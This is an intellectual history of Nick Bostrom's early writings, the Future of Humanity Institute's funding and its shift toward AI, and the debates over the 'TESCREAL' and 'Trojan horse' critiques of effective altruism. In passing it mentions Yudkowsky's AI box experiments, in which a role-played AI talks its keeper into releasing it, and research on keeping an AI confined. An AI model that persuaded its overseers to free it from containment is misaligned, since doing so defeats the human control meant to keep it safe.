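Bostrom wrote *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) for specialists in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It appeared in a volume from the International Institute of Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics. Bostrom argued that superintelligence would raise ethical problems quite unlike those of existing automation. He also argued that it would be the most important invention ever made, because it would do research with superhuman efficiency, bringing explosive progress in every scientific and technological field.

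*Astronomical Waste*, which appeared in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, is about technology in general rather than AI. Bostrom wrote it for utilitarians, who judge actions by the well-being they produce, and in particular for those who count the well-being of everyone who might ever live. They seem to have a strong reason to hurry technological development, because each century of delay wastes the lives that could have been lived in that century. Beard and Torres give his figures for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It may contain 10^13 stars, and if each could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there per century. The figure would be about 10^38 if our descendants used planets as computers to run simulated minds and those lives counted as much as ours.

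Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should put safety first. A worked example shows why:

1. Suppose that civilisation, once it has spread through the supercluster, can last a billion years, or 10^7 centuries. At 10^38 lives per century, 10^45 lives are at stake.
2. A century's delay loses 10^38 of them. An existential disaster loses them all.
3. Cutting the risk of disaster by one percentage point therefore saves 10^43 lives on average.
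4. That equals the loss from 10^5 centuries of delay, or 10 million years.
5. No realistic safety measure would hold technology back for nearly so long, so even a small reduction in risk is worth more than any achievable gain in speed.

The comparison between safety and speed depends on how long the future lasts, not on how many people live in it. With 10^23 lives per century instead of 10^38, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of 10 million years. If civilisation could survive for only 10,000 years, the same cut would be worth a delay of a century, and speed would become a serious competing priority.

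The argument gives a utilitarian basis to a rule Bostrom had proposed the year before. The rule, which he called "Maxipok", says that people should maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it only as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims too.

Many philosophers would reject the premise that possible people count. Beard and Torres quote Jan Narveson, who favours "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people". Someone who cares only about people now alive has much more reason to hurry. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom noted that if a good future has to include most of the people alive today, even a smooth transition to it in eighty years would come too late, unless life extension or cryonics had saved them. He left open whether a good future has to include them.

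*Astronomical Waste* also ranks safety above speed without showing that the two conflict. Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early, as a defence against other dangers. A reader could accept every step of the paper's argument and conclude that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible.

The moral premise is much older than transhumanism. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that human extinction would be the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. According to Beard and Torres, Bostrom also built on Ćirković's estimate of the lives lost for each century that people delay colonising the galaxy. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom broadened the case, claiming that many theories of value, not just utilitarianism, give enormous weight to small reductions in existential risk.

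### Where the three rules disagree

The rules classify *Astronomical Waste* differently. It is inside the network under the author rule, because Bostrom was chairing the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, but outside it under the venue rule, because *Utilitas* is an academic journal of moral philosophy. The source rule gives no single answer. The paper's ethics came from the utilitarian tradition, and its estimate of lost lives came from an astrophysicist, though one who had already written a paper with Bostrom. The idea of simulated minds was common among transhumanists.

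The author rule is too broad as a general test, because it would count Bostrom's article on the doomsday argument in the philosophy journal *Mind* and his technical work on probability. But it does prevent the gross error of counting five papers by the same man as five independent warnings, even if they appeared in different journals.

Of Bostrom's papers, the venue rule includes only *Existential Risks*. It excludes *Predictions from Philosophy?*, which invites readers to join the association, yet it includes Moravec's estimate of computing power merely because he gave it to the association's journal. Venue is more useful as evidence of independent judgement. The editors of *Utilitas* had no evident stake in transhumanism and found the paper worth printing, though they need not have agreed with it. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), published in *Futures*, argued that human-level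 machine intelligence might well appear within half a century. *Futures* went further than *Utilitas* by also running a symposium of commentaries on the article, to which Bostrom replied.

The source rule is the best of the three for tracing the origin of an idea, provided that historians apply it to passages instead of whole papers. *Existential Risks* as a whole draws most heavily on academic work, but its passage on superintelligence does not. The rule's main weakness is that writers seldom cite conversations. Bostrom had read Clemmensen's messages about runaway machines in 1996, but he does not thank Clemmensen or list any work under that name in the 2002 paper.

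### The papers under each boundary

The label boundary, which starts the network when people began using its names, excludes all five papers because Bostrom finished them years earlier. This is right for the utilitarian argument, which effective altruists only took up later. But the boundary would also treat the passage on superintelligence in *Existential Risks* as independent of Yudkowsky, which is wrong because the passage cites him.

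Under the organisational boundary, the papers of 1997 and 1998 are too early to count as part of the network. *Existential Risks* counts because it relies on a Singularity Institute document, one of the institute's founders commented on it, and the association published it. The two papers of 2003 count if Bostrom's chairmanship is enough, but not if the test is where they were published. *Astronomical Waste* is better left out, because its central argument came from moral philosophy and astronomy and shows no obvious influence from the institute.

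The transhumanist boundary groups everything Bostrom wrote in these years with the Extropians' warnings. This is reasonable for his concern about AI, which he had voiced on their mailing list before he wrote any of the papers, but less so for his general approach to extinction, much of which he shared with Leslie.

If influence is the test, all five papers belong to the network, and so does Leslie's *The End of the World*, because Bostrom used it so heavily. Leslie is still an independent source, since his book came out before the first of Bostrom's papers.

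## The Future of Humanity Institute at its founding

In 2005 Bostrom, who until then had published on his own, became director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. An institute is harder to place in this history than a person or a paper, because its staff, funders and research interests can all change while its name stays the same.

Much of what historians know about life inside the institute comes from Anders Sandberg, who worked there almost from the beginning and wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), as Oxford was closing it. He says the report can serve as an oral history but warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The warning is fair, because he lists "existential risks" and "astronomical waste" among the concepts that members invented at the institute, although Bostrom published on both before the institute existed.

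### James Martin's money and Oxford's rules

The James Martin 21st Century School, a group of Oxford research institutes now called the Oxford Martin School, funded Bostrom's institute for an initial three years. James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist, had endowed the School, and he argued for the institute whenever he visited Oxford. He thought the twenty-first century would be "make or break" for civilisation, a view that suited Bostrom's interests. The wiki chronology *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the founding to June 2005, though the institute's first report on its achievements starts in November.

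Sandberg puts the School's first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or a little under £200,000 a year. In the early years this supported a director and only three salaried researchers. According to the chronology, Sandberg arrived in January 2006, Rebecca Roache at some point that year, and Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel in December. REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study for the British government's assessment of university research, instead gives 2005 as Sandberg's starting year. The institute therefore consisted of Bostrom and at most one colleague at its founding in 2005.

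The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, so its staff worked mostly among moral philosophers. Heather Bradshaw-Martin, a member of the Centre's staff, helped to set up the institute. Martin's School also paid for a second project in the faculty, on the ethics of biology and medicine. In June 2006 the *BEP Newsletter* (2006), published by the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, advertised weekly graduate seminars on topics relevant to both projects. By November, according to a later issue, Bostrom, Roache and Shackel had joined a reading group on Derek Parfit's next book, and a visiting speaker had given the seminar an overview of the doomsday argument.

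The university also had some control over whom the institute hired and what it wrote. Outside faculty sat on the appointment panels, and the institute had to hire some researchers for their ability to produce work other academics would understand. Sandberg recalls that the staff felt strongly constrained to write recognisably academic papers, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to pay the bills.

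### Human enhancement before AI

The institute's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of improving human abilities. The Oxford partners, Bostrom's institute and the Uehiro Centre, worked on cognitive enhancement, such as drugs for memory or attention. Sandberg says they aimed to deliver what the grant required and to keep some time for the questions that really interested them.

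A 2006 paper by Bostrom and Toby Ord shows what this research was like. Under their "reversal test", someone who objects to raising a human trait, such as intelligence, must consider whether lowering it would be an improvement. If she thinks either change would be bad, she is claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and owes a reason for thinking so. If she has none, she may be biased towards the status quo. The conclusion suited transhumanists, but the argument doesn't depend on any transhumanist premise, and the paper appeared in *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral philosophy.

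Sandberg calls AI "a major focus since the earliest days", but elsewhere he writes that although members had discussed the danger for many years, it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research" before the shift that began about 2009.

The second account fits the documents of the time better. On its first web page, the Future of Humanity Institute said it would study how "anticipated technological developments may change human beings", without singling out any technology. In a speech at the institute's welcome event, Bostrom named three streams of work: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for thinking about very large questions. In December 2005 he and the physicist Max Tegmark published a paper in *Nature* on doomsday catastrophes. They asked how far people can infer from the Earth's survival that such disasters are rare, given that nobody would be here to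 notice if it had been destroyed.

The second stream included AI as one danger among several. In its introduction to an interview with Bostrom, the philosophy journal Collapse said that the existential risks the institute considered ranged from natural catastrophes to "the emergence of nonhuman intelligences".

### In or out in 2005

In 2005 neither the institute nor anyone else met the test of *self-description*, because neither of the network's later names was in use. The institute presented itself as a multidisciplinary research centre.

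The institute *shared people* with organised transhumanism. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Sandberg had helped write its founding texts.

A tie to the Singularity Institute is harder to find. Bostrom's *CV* lists three Oxford posts that began in 2005 (the directorship, a fellowship at St Cross College and a one-year fellowship at another institute named after Martin), but no position at the Singularity Institute for that year. Sandberg's history and the chronology don't mention one for any of the early researchers either. These sources contain no evidence of a shared post, though an unpaid advisory role is still possible, since people often leave such roles off a list of positions. The Singularity Institute's own list of advisers from 2005 would show whether anyone held one.

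The new institute easily met the test of *shared ideas* with Yudkowsky, because Bostrom brought his work on existential risk with him, including the 2002 passage that cites Yudkowsky on badly programmed machines. It did not meet the test of *shared money or posts*, since Martin's School paid for it. It also had no *shared forum* with Yudkowsky, although Bostrom and Sandberg had both argued with him or alongside him on the Extropians' list.

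The case for counting the institute as part of the network from the start rests on its founder, its first researcher and those ideas. The institute had only one or two staff, so it consisted of little else. A historian who places Bostrom in the network in 2004 needs a reason to exclude him once he founded the institute.

The other side can point mainly to the source of the money and the university's supervision. Martin could have declined to renew the grant after three years, the philosophers on the panels could have refused a candidate, and none of them needed to agree with the Extropians about anything. The other side can also argue that effective altruism did not yet exist, but this is weak because it shows only that the name was missing.

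Both cases are partly right. The institute as an organisation was outside the network in 2005, although its director, Bostrom, was part of it. A warning about AI from the institute that year would not have been a new origin, because Bostrom had been making the same warning since 1996. But the institute's judgement would have been independent of the network, whose donors and organisations had no control over its budget.

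### Overcoming Bias and the 2008 conference

The first institutional link was Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how people reason badly and how they might do better, which published its first post on 20 November 2006. Sandberg describes the blog as part of the institute's outreach, whereas according to the chronology, Hanson started it and the institute seems to have supported it at the beginning. The two descriptions are compatible, because Hanson was a research associate of the institute. It later became his personal blog.

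One of the earliest snapshots of the site lists 21 contributors, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache and Shackel. Of the four researchers who had arrived by the end of 2006, only Hillerbrand is missing. The list also includes Hal Finney, another veteran of the 1990s discussions, and Carl Shulman, who had let Yudkowsky out of the box the year before. The economist Justin Wolfers and the philosopher Michael Huemer are listed too, so the blog also drew contributors from outside the old mailing list.

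From 2007 on, members of the institute who wrote about AI probably knew Yudkowsky's arguments, which were appearing on a blog that the institute supported and most of its researchers wrote for. As with the Extropians' list, taking part does not prove agreement.

The institute held its first large conference, on global catastrophic risks, from 17 to 20 July 2008. AI was one of several subjects, and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. James Hughes and James Martin attended. In an informal survey, which the institute describes in its online *Reports*, participants estimated the chance of different kinds of disaster before 2100. That September, Oxford University Press published a companion book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, with a foreword by Martin Rees.

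Yudkowsky's talk is weak evidence that the institute had joined the network by 2008, although it is the best known. Organisers often invite speakers from outside their own circle, and this conference was meant to bring together people who worked on different dangers. On the following Monday the institute helped to run a workshop for a quite different audience. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) reports that day's discussion. Sir Crispin Tickell was a former British diplomat whose programme at Martin's School studied how governments could plan ahead, and the participants drew up recommendations for government. Sharing a platform with Yudkowsky is no better evidence that the institute belonged to his network than sharing one with Tickell is that it belonged to the British policy establishment.

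The blog is better evidence because it lasted for years and people answered one another on it. Because of the blog, the institute meets the test of *shared forum* in 2008, as well as those of *shared people* and *shared ideas*. It still does not meet the test of *self-description*.

The record on *shared money or posts* is incomplete. Most of the institute's known income still came from Martin's School and from grants such as ENHANCE, but in 2008 and 2009 the institute also reported gifts from the Bright Horizons Foundation and three unnamed philanthropists. Nobody can check whether any of those three also gave to the Singularity Institute.

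By 2008, the institute was part of the network through which ideas spread, but others in that network still had little power to put pressure on the institute's conclusions.

### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate research project and, in 2014, *Superintelligence*. Sandberg says the problem turned out to be deeper than anyone at the institute had expected. Enhancement was also losing its appeal. By 2010 the staff thought it would have little impact over the coming years compared with catastrophic risks and AI, and the academic debate about it had settled into fixed positions.

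The institute held its first AI conference from 14 to 17 January 2011. Bostrom's colleagues circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to attendees. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The institute then hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in September 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. It held a second AI conference in December 2012, on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Another followed in September 2013, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as keynote speaker.

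The institute's research now overlapped closely with that of the Singularity Institute. In a 2010 technical report, Armstrong had studied how to make an AI indifferent to particular facts about the world. In 2012 he, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on keeping an AI confined and using it only to answer questions, the situation that Yudkowsky had acted out in his AI box experiments. The same year Bostrom defended the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If he was right, nobody could count on a very intelligent machine to be kind. Sandberg says that in such papers the institute "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community".

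### In or out in 2012

For the first time, the question of *self-description* can be answered, and the institute did not call itself rationalist or effective-altruist. In October 2011 its website called it "the leading research centre looking at big-picture questions for human civilization". But *Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, describes the institute as an affiliate of LessWrong and Overcoming Bias.

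The shared forum had become LessWrong. The institute sponsored the site when it opened in 2009, although the chronology describes the institute's direct contribution as minimal. LessWrong users took a close interest in the institute. In September 2011 Kaj Sotala compared its achievements with those of the Singularity Institute, and in November 2012 another user asked how much more money it could put to good use.

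The institute wanted money from the network's donors. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong comment in which one of its members explained that without enough private donations the staff had to "chase academic funding pots" and do work they thought less important. The writer added that it would be unfortunate if donors then held that work against them. The comment complicates the idea that outside funding kept the institute independent, because academic money also limited its researchers' freedom to follow their own judgement. It pushed them towards different subjects, and they saw the network's donors as a way to avoid that pressure.

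Those donors were not yet the institute's main funders. The largest new grant of the period, £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, again came from the Oxford Martin School, through a programme on future technology that Bostrom also directed. A private donor added £225,000. The school's *The Future of Humanity Institute* says that direct funding ended in 2012, presumably because the later grant went through Bostrom's programme.

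Ord was one of the *shared people*. He had been working with Bostrom since 2006 and had started Giving What We Can in 2009, so the institute now had a close tie to effective altruism's founders as well as to Yudkowsky. A photograph in Sandberg's report shows staff of the institute and of the Singularity Institute discussing future plans over breakfast in December 2012.

The institute's use of short contracts may also have narrowed the range of opinion within it. Because Oxford made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, the institute offered contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, renewed about 30 per cent of them. He says this kept the people who loved the work. It could also have kept the people who thought the work important, in which case their agreement about AI would count for less by Barnett's test. Sandberg insists that the institute prized new ideas and intellectual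 honesty, but an insider would have trouble noticing such an effect.

By the end of 2012, AI had become one of the institute's main subjects. The institute belonged to the rationalist and effective-altruist network and had contributed people, a forum and ideas to it, but its money still came mainly from elsewhere.

### Effective altruism's debt, and the institute's

Sandberg writes that there was "substantial cross-pollination" between the Future of Humanity Institute and effective altruism. He says that effective altruists took from the institute ideas such as existential risk and concern for humanity's place in the universe, and that the institute learned from them to choose research topics where its own work would make the greatest difference. In its closing statement, the institute also claims a part in the "germination" of effective altruism.

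The dates don't fit very well with the claim that effective altruism germinated at the institute. Giving What We Can began with global poverty. Ord's early argument was that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who fails to compare them can easily lose 99 per cent of the good she might have done. That argument has no obvious source in Bostrom's work. The institute's ideas became important to effective altruists once they turned to existential risk, as when Nick Beckstead defended such work on GiveWell's blog in 2010. It is safer to say that the institute gave Ord, one of the movement's founders, colleagues and the subject of his later book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020).

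Effective altruism's influence on the institute is also hard to date. The institute was already choosing topics by their likely payoff in 2006, before effective altruism had a name, so Bostrom cannot have learned this from effective altruists at that time. In the institute's first newsletter, in April 2006, he promised to concentrate on questions where new insights "would bring the greatest payoff" for humanity's ability to navigate its future. On its first web page, the institute wrote of finding "high-leverage points" where a moderate investment could do a great deal.

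Clearer evidence of effective altruists' influence on the institute appears about a decade after its founding. In the statements of purpose collected in Sandberg's appendix, the institute described its work from 2005 to 2011 in general terms, as careful thinking about big questions. In 2016 it said it looked for questions that were critically important, unduly neglected, and open to some useful new insight. Effective altruists compare causes by almost the same three standards: scale, neglect and tractability. The institute probably adopted their vocabulary to describe something it had long been doing.

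Influence ran both ways, as Sandberg says, but mostly after 2009 and at different times in each direction. It is difficult to be more exact because Ord worked with both groups, and there may be no fact about which of them influenced the other through him.

### Entering by degrees

An organisation can join a network over several years, and this one did. The four boundaries respond to the change very differently.

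| Boundary | 2005 | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Outside | Outside | Outside as a body, though some of its circle, such as Ord, were inside |
| Organisational | Outside, unless a shared post comes to light | Inside, through Overcoming Bias | Inside |
| Transhumanist | Inside, through Bostrom | Inside | Inside |
| Influence | Inside, through Bostrom's earlier papers | Inside | Inside |

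Only the organisational boundary shows the institute entering the network, and it dates the entry about right. The label boundary would exclude *Superintelligence* because the institute had not declared itself part of the network, although Bostrom wrote the book while his colleagues were sponsoring LessWrong and meeting Yudkowsky's staff. The transhumanist boundary would wrongly include Roache and Hillerbrand from the day they were hired, because of their director's transhumanist past.

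When counting warnings, a document's date matters more than the institute that published it. No AI publication from the institute by Bostrom or a close colleague can be a new origin, whatever its year, but the weight of the institute's judgement changed over time, most of all well after 2012. In 2017 and 2018 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, made the institute two grants totalling £14.9 million. This was more than three times the total that Sandberg reports from Martin's School, private donors and the insurer Amlin between 2005 and 2016. The institute never spent a large part of the grants because the faculty had stopped it from hiring. When members of the institute endorsed the case for AI risk in 2012, they knew the network's arguments intimately but drew most of their pay from outside it. By 2018 their most important funder was part of the network.

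## Where published histories and critics draw the line

Historians and critics draw the network's boundary in different places because their questions led them to study different things, including a field, a set of ideologies, a movement and a mailing list. Some wanted to explain how human extinction became an academic subject. Others asked why companies are trying to build superhuman AI, or why a movement known for buying mosquito nets also cares so much about AI safety. They seldom asked whether a body such as the Future of Humanity Institute belonged to the network in 2005.

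### Waves of research

In 2020, and again in 2024, Beard and Torres published a history of the academic study of existential risk. They divide the field into a transhumanist wave, an effective-altruist wave that grew after 2009, and a recent wave of researchers who study how disasters arise from complex global systems. They distinguish the waves by the researchers' definitions, values, methods and ways of classifying risks.

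The definitions show the difference best. In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never become posthuman. In a "shriek", they become posthuman, but in a narrow and undesirable way. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses everything we value. The last three make sense only to someone who regards becoming posthuman as part of humanity's potential.

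In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed a definition without that assumption. They called an event existential if it destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. If humanity is equally likely to have a future worth 100 units or one worth nothing, the expected value is 50. A world tyranny that cuts the chance of the good future to one in ten lowers the expected value to 10. It would count as an existential disaster even if the tyranny later collapsed and humanity recovered. Someone with no interest in posthumans can accept this definition, and Beard and Torres say that effective altruists had no prior commitment to transhumanism.

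All four disputed cases therefore fall before the effective-altruist wave. In describing the transhumanist wave, Beard and Torres mention a community that formed with the help of the internet in the late 1980s and 1990s, but they don't name the Extropians or the World Transhumanist Association. They start the field with Bostrom's *Existential Risks* of 2002, so his papers of 1997 and 1998 are too early to be part of it. The Oxford institute belongs to the transhumanist wave and later received support from effective altruists.

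Beard and Torres choose 2002 because, they say, earlier writers tended to focus on particular catastrophes, while Bostrom looked at existential risk as a whole. But they also mention Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), a book-length survey of the disasters that might end humanity, and Leslie's 1996 book covered many of these disasters too. They have a reasonable reply to this objection, which is that Bostrom was also concerned with futures in which people survive but never flourish. That may justify 2002 as the start of a field, but warnings about AI began earlier. Bostrom gave his own in 1996, and Beard and Torres trace the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an essay Samuel Butler wrote in 1863.

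The waves also don't separate people cleanly. Beard and Torres discuss Yudkowsky's hopes for the Singularity under the transhumanist wave, but they list Overcoming Bias, which they say he founded with Hanson, among the blogs closely associated with effective altruism. They themselves deny that the waves are "cohesive social groups or schools of thought". They say that many scholars moved between waves without noticing much change in their outlook, and that the vast majority of researchers in the transhumanist wave came to embrace effective altruism. Bostrom belongs to at least two of the waves, so a historian who treated them as separate sources would count him more than once.

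### The TESCREAL bundle

Beard's co-author, now Émile Torres, has since drawn a much wider line with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres group together seven ideologies whose initials make up the acronym:

- Transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism, the last of which is the belief that the Singularity will help bring about a technological utopia.
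- Cosmism, the hope that humans will merge with technology and eventually re-engineer space and time.
- Rationalism and effective altruism, meaning the two communities at the centre of the network.
- Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future should be a top priority.

Torres explained the reasons for treating the seven as one in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an article for Truthdig that appeared before the paper. There are four main grounds:

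1. *Descent.* Each ideology grew out of earlier ones and took its shape from them, beginning in the late 1980s. Torres compares the result to suburban sprawl, in which neighbouring towns grow until nobody can see where one ends.
2. *Shared people.* Those who developed one ideology often helped to develop others, and the communities have always overlapped. Torres names Bostrom, Yudkowsky, William MacAskill, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried as people with links to several.
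3. *Eugenics.* Torres regards transhumanism as a form of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 2002 Bostrom listed, as a possible existential risk, the chance that less intellectually gifted people would have more children.
4. *A common utopia.* Members look forward to abundance, immortality and the settlement of space by posthumans, and many regard superintelligent AI as the most direct way there.

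The Extropians, the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom's early papers and the institute he founded all fall inside the boundary on these grounds. Torres concedes that Extropianism is mostly defunct, but includes it because it passed on values such as "perpetual progress" to its successors.

The argument from descent is sound for the rationalists, because Yudkowsky spent years among the Extropians before he started LessWrong. It is much weaker for effective altruism. GiveWell and Giving What We Can set out to help the world's poor, and their founders drew on philosophers such as Peter Singer. Rationalists influenced the movement early on but founded neither organization, though Torres describes effective altruism as what happens when rationalists "pivot to questions of ethics".

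The argument from shared people depends on who counts as a "TESCREAList", and Torres's article defines the term in two ways. Near the beginning, it means someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies. Later, it means anyone with a link to more than one. Under the looser definition, an Extropian of 1995 who longed for the Singularity qualifies. So does an effective altruist of 2020 who is also a longtermist but finds transhumanism repellent, even though the two may have none of the seven ideologies in common.

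Gebru and Torres center their paper on eugenics, arguing that the Anglo-American eugenics tradition underlies much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that its discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building it. Even if they are right, descent from eugenics is a poor test of who belongs to a network. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who helped found modern statistics, were also eugenicists, but that does not place every statistician in one network with them.

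The shared utopia is the best of the four grounds for the grouping, given the question Gebru and Torres were asking. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. To answer that question, it makes sense to group the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people have a moral obligation to develop AI, with Yudkowsky, who wants them to stop. The grouping is less useful for a history of warnings about AI, since Andreessen considers the danger very small and has not warned of it.

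### What the critics of the bundle say

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), accepts part of the case. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats as seen by a medieval peasant, who would notice that both parties believe in elections, free speech and equal laws, and could fairly call the whole arrangement "liberal democracy".

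Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who joins it. An effective altruist may find the arguments about AI convincing but reject transhumanism and Extropianism. Torres could answer that the article already describes a range of positions, from people who fear doom to people who want to accelerate AI development. That is a fair answer about shared premises, but it would require Torres to give up the claim that we can tell what someone believes from their membership.

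Brennan also argues that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, and someone who doubts it will not. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. This goes too far, because philosophy affects how much weight a person gives to extinction compared with other harms. But Brennan's argument points to a possibility the bundle leaves out, that a person can become convinced of the danger on technical grounds and care about it only because she and her children might die.

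Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Brennan points out that Torres is a former longtermist who came to think the ideology was deeply harmful. Brennan's reply appeared in *Asterisk*. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) describes *Asterisk* as an effective-altruist magazine and lists it among the projects of the movement's central organisation.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes attacked the bundle from the left in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of the critics' complaints about the seven ideologies and the technology elite, but accuse the critics of reasoning like conspiracy theorists by linking people and institutions into a single reactionary plot. They argue that each ideology has a progressive wing that the critics ignore, and that condemning them all makes it harder to think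 about new technologies. Two years later, they discussed the acronym's problems again on the podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (Bungacast, 2025).

Hughes is his own best example that transhumanists do not share one politics. As an officer of the World Transhumanist Association, he wanted governments to regulate the technologies and distribute the benefits, which is not a reactionary programme. But he also worked with Bostrom for years, so his example does not count against the claims about descent and shared people. The charge of conspiracy also does not fit Torres's comparison with suburban sprawl very well, because sprawl happens when nobody plans a city.

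*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, applies the critics' method to the critics themselves. It assembles a rival bundle of traits, including "therapeutic", "traditionalist" and "localist", and traces it from Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics against Calvinism, through the romantic opponents of the Enlightenment, to the environmental and anti-globalisation activists of the 1990s. Serious or not, the post shows how easy it is to construct a lineage from resemblances, since few of those activists had probably read the royalist Anglicans. The lineage from the Extropians to LessWrong is much better supported, because the same people wrote in both places and their messages survive.

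### Whether Torres's two accounts agree

Torres co-wrote both the history that separates the transhumanists from the effective altruists and the paper that groups them together. The two works conflict less than they appear to, because they classify different things. Beard and Torres divide research into periods by its concepts, and one person can work in several periods. Gebru and Torres group ideologies, which Torres's article puts in roughly the same order of appearance. Communities can overlap heavily without forming a cohesive group, so the disclaimer about the waves does not contradict the claim about shared people.

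The history and the article conflict over where effective altruism came from. In the history, Ord decides to give away much of his income after reading Derek Parfit, Singer and others, then starts Giving What We Can when people ask how to do the same, all without drawing on transhumanism. In the article, the movement is an offshoot of rationalism, and transhumanism is the "backbone" of the whole bundle. The history fits the record better. Beard may have been responsible for its more cautious account, or Torres may have changed position after 2020, though the chapter appeared again in 2024 with its account of Ord unchanged.

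### Effective altruism as a Trojan horse

Mollie Gleiberman comes closer than Torres to alleging a plan. In her working paper, she calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and the work on global poverty a stepping stone to the founders' more radical aims. Her claim that the people and aims of effective altruism were continuous with those of the transhumanists needs to be treated separately from her claim that the movement's leaders used the work on poverty to bring transhumanism in.

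Gleiberman spent four years reading what effective altruists published online, without taking part, and collected more than 12,000 texts. She analysed 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia, a utilitarian forum defunct since 2014. She also used archived web pages to follow changes in organisations' stated missions, and traced who gave money to whom.

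The evidence of continuity in people is strong, above all for the Oxford branch of the movement:

- Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004. He was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can and first announced it on Felicifia. Bostrom helped to make its first logo.
- Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with showing him how to compare health charities, was by 2006 promoting the reduction of existential risk as the cheapest way to save lives.
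- Pablo Stafforini founded the Argentine chapter of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, and was later MacAskill's research assistant.
- Carl Shulman set out an agenda on Felicifia in 2007 that Gleiberman considers virtually identical to present-day longtermism.
- Nick Beckstead helped to start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010. In 2011 he entered part of his doctoral work on existential risk in a contest run by Bostrom's institute, and won.

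Transhumanists' aims also carried over into effective altruism, as did some of their reasoning. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" In 2006 Aubrey de Grey argued that research on ageing would save more lives than anything else, because more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that hardly ever kill the young. Transhumanists were thus comparing causes by lives saved per dollar before GiveWell existed. Gleiberman calls this effort to present transhumanism as a way of saving lives "transhumanitarianism".

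She therefore puts all four disputed cases in one story, which starts with the Extropians in the 1980s. In her account, the World Transhumanist Association and the Oxford institute were attempts to make the Extropians' ideas respectable. She calls Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* the "lodestar" and credits it with turning existential risk into a charitable cause.

The claim about intent is harder to support. Gleiberman distinguishes "public-facing" material, which was about poverty, from the "core" discussions in which leaders prioritized AI and existential risk. New members came for the poverty work, and some moved on to the core. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers often followed this path. Beckstead presented himself in the press as a campaigner against poverty while writing about extinction.

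But the origins of the poverty work count against the idea that it was planned as a Trojan horse. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, the best-known part of that work, in New York, and Gleiberman reports no tie between them and the transhumanists at the time. In 2012, the year she gives for the movement's formal launch, Karnofsky advised donors not to support the Singularity Institute.

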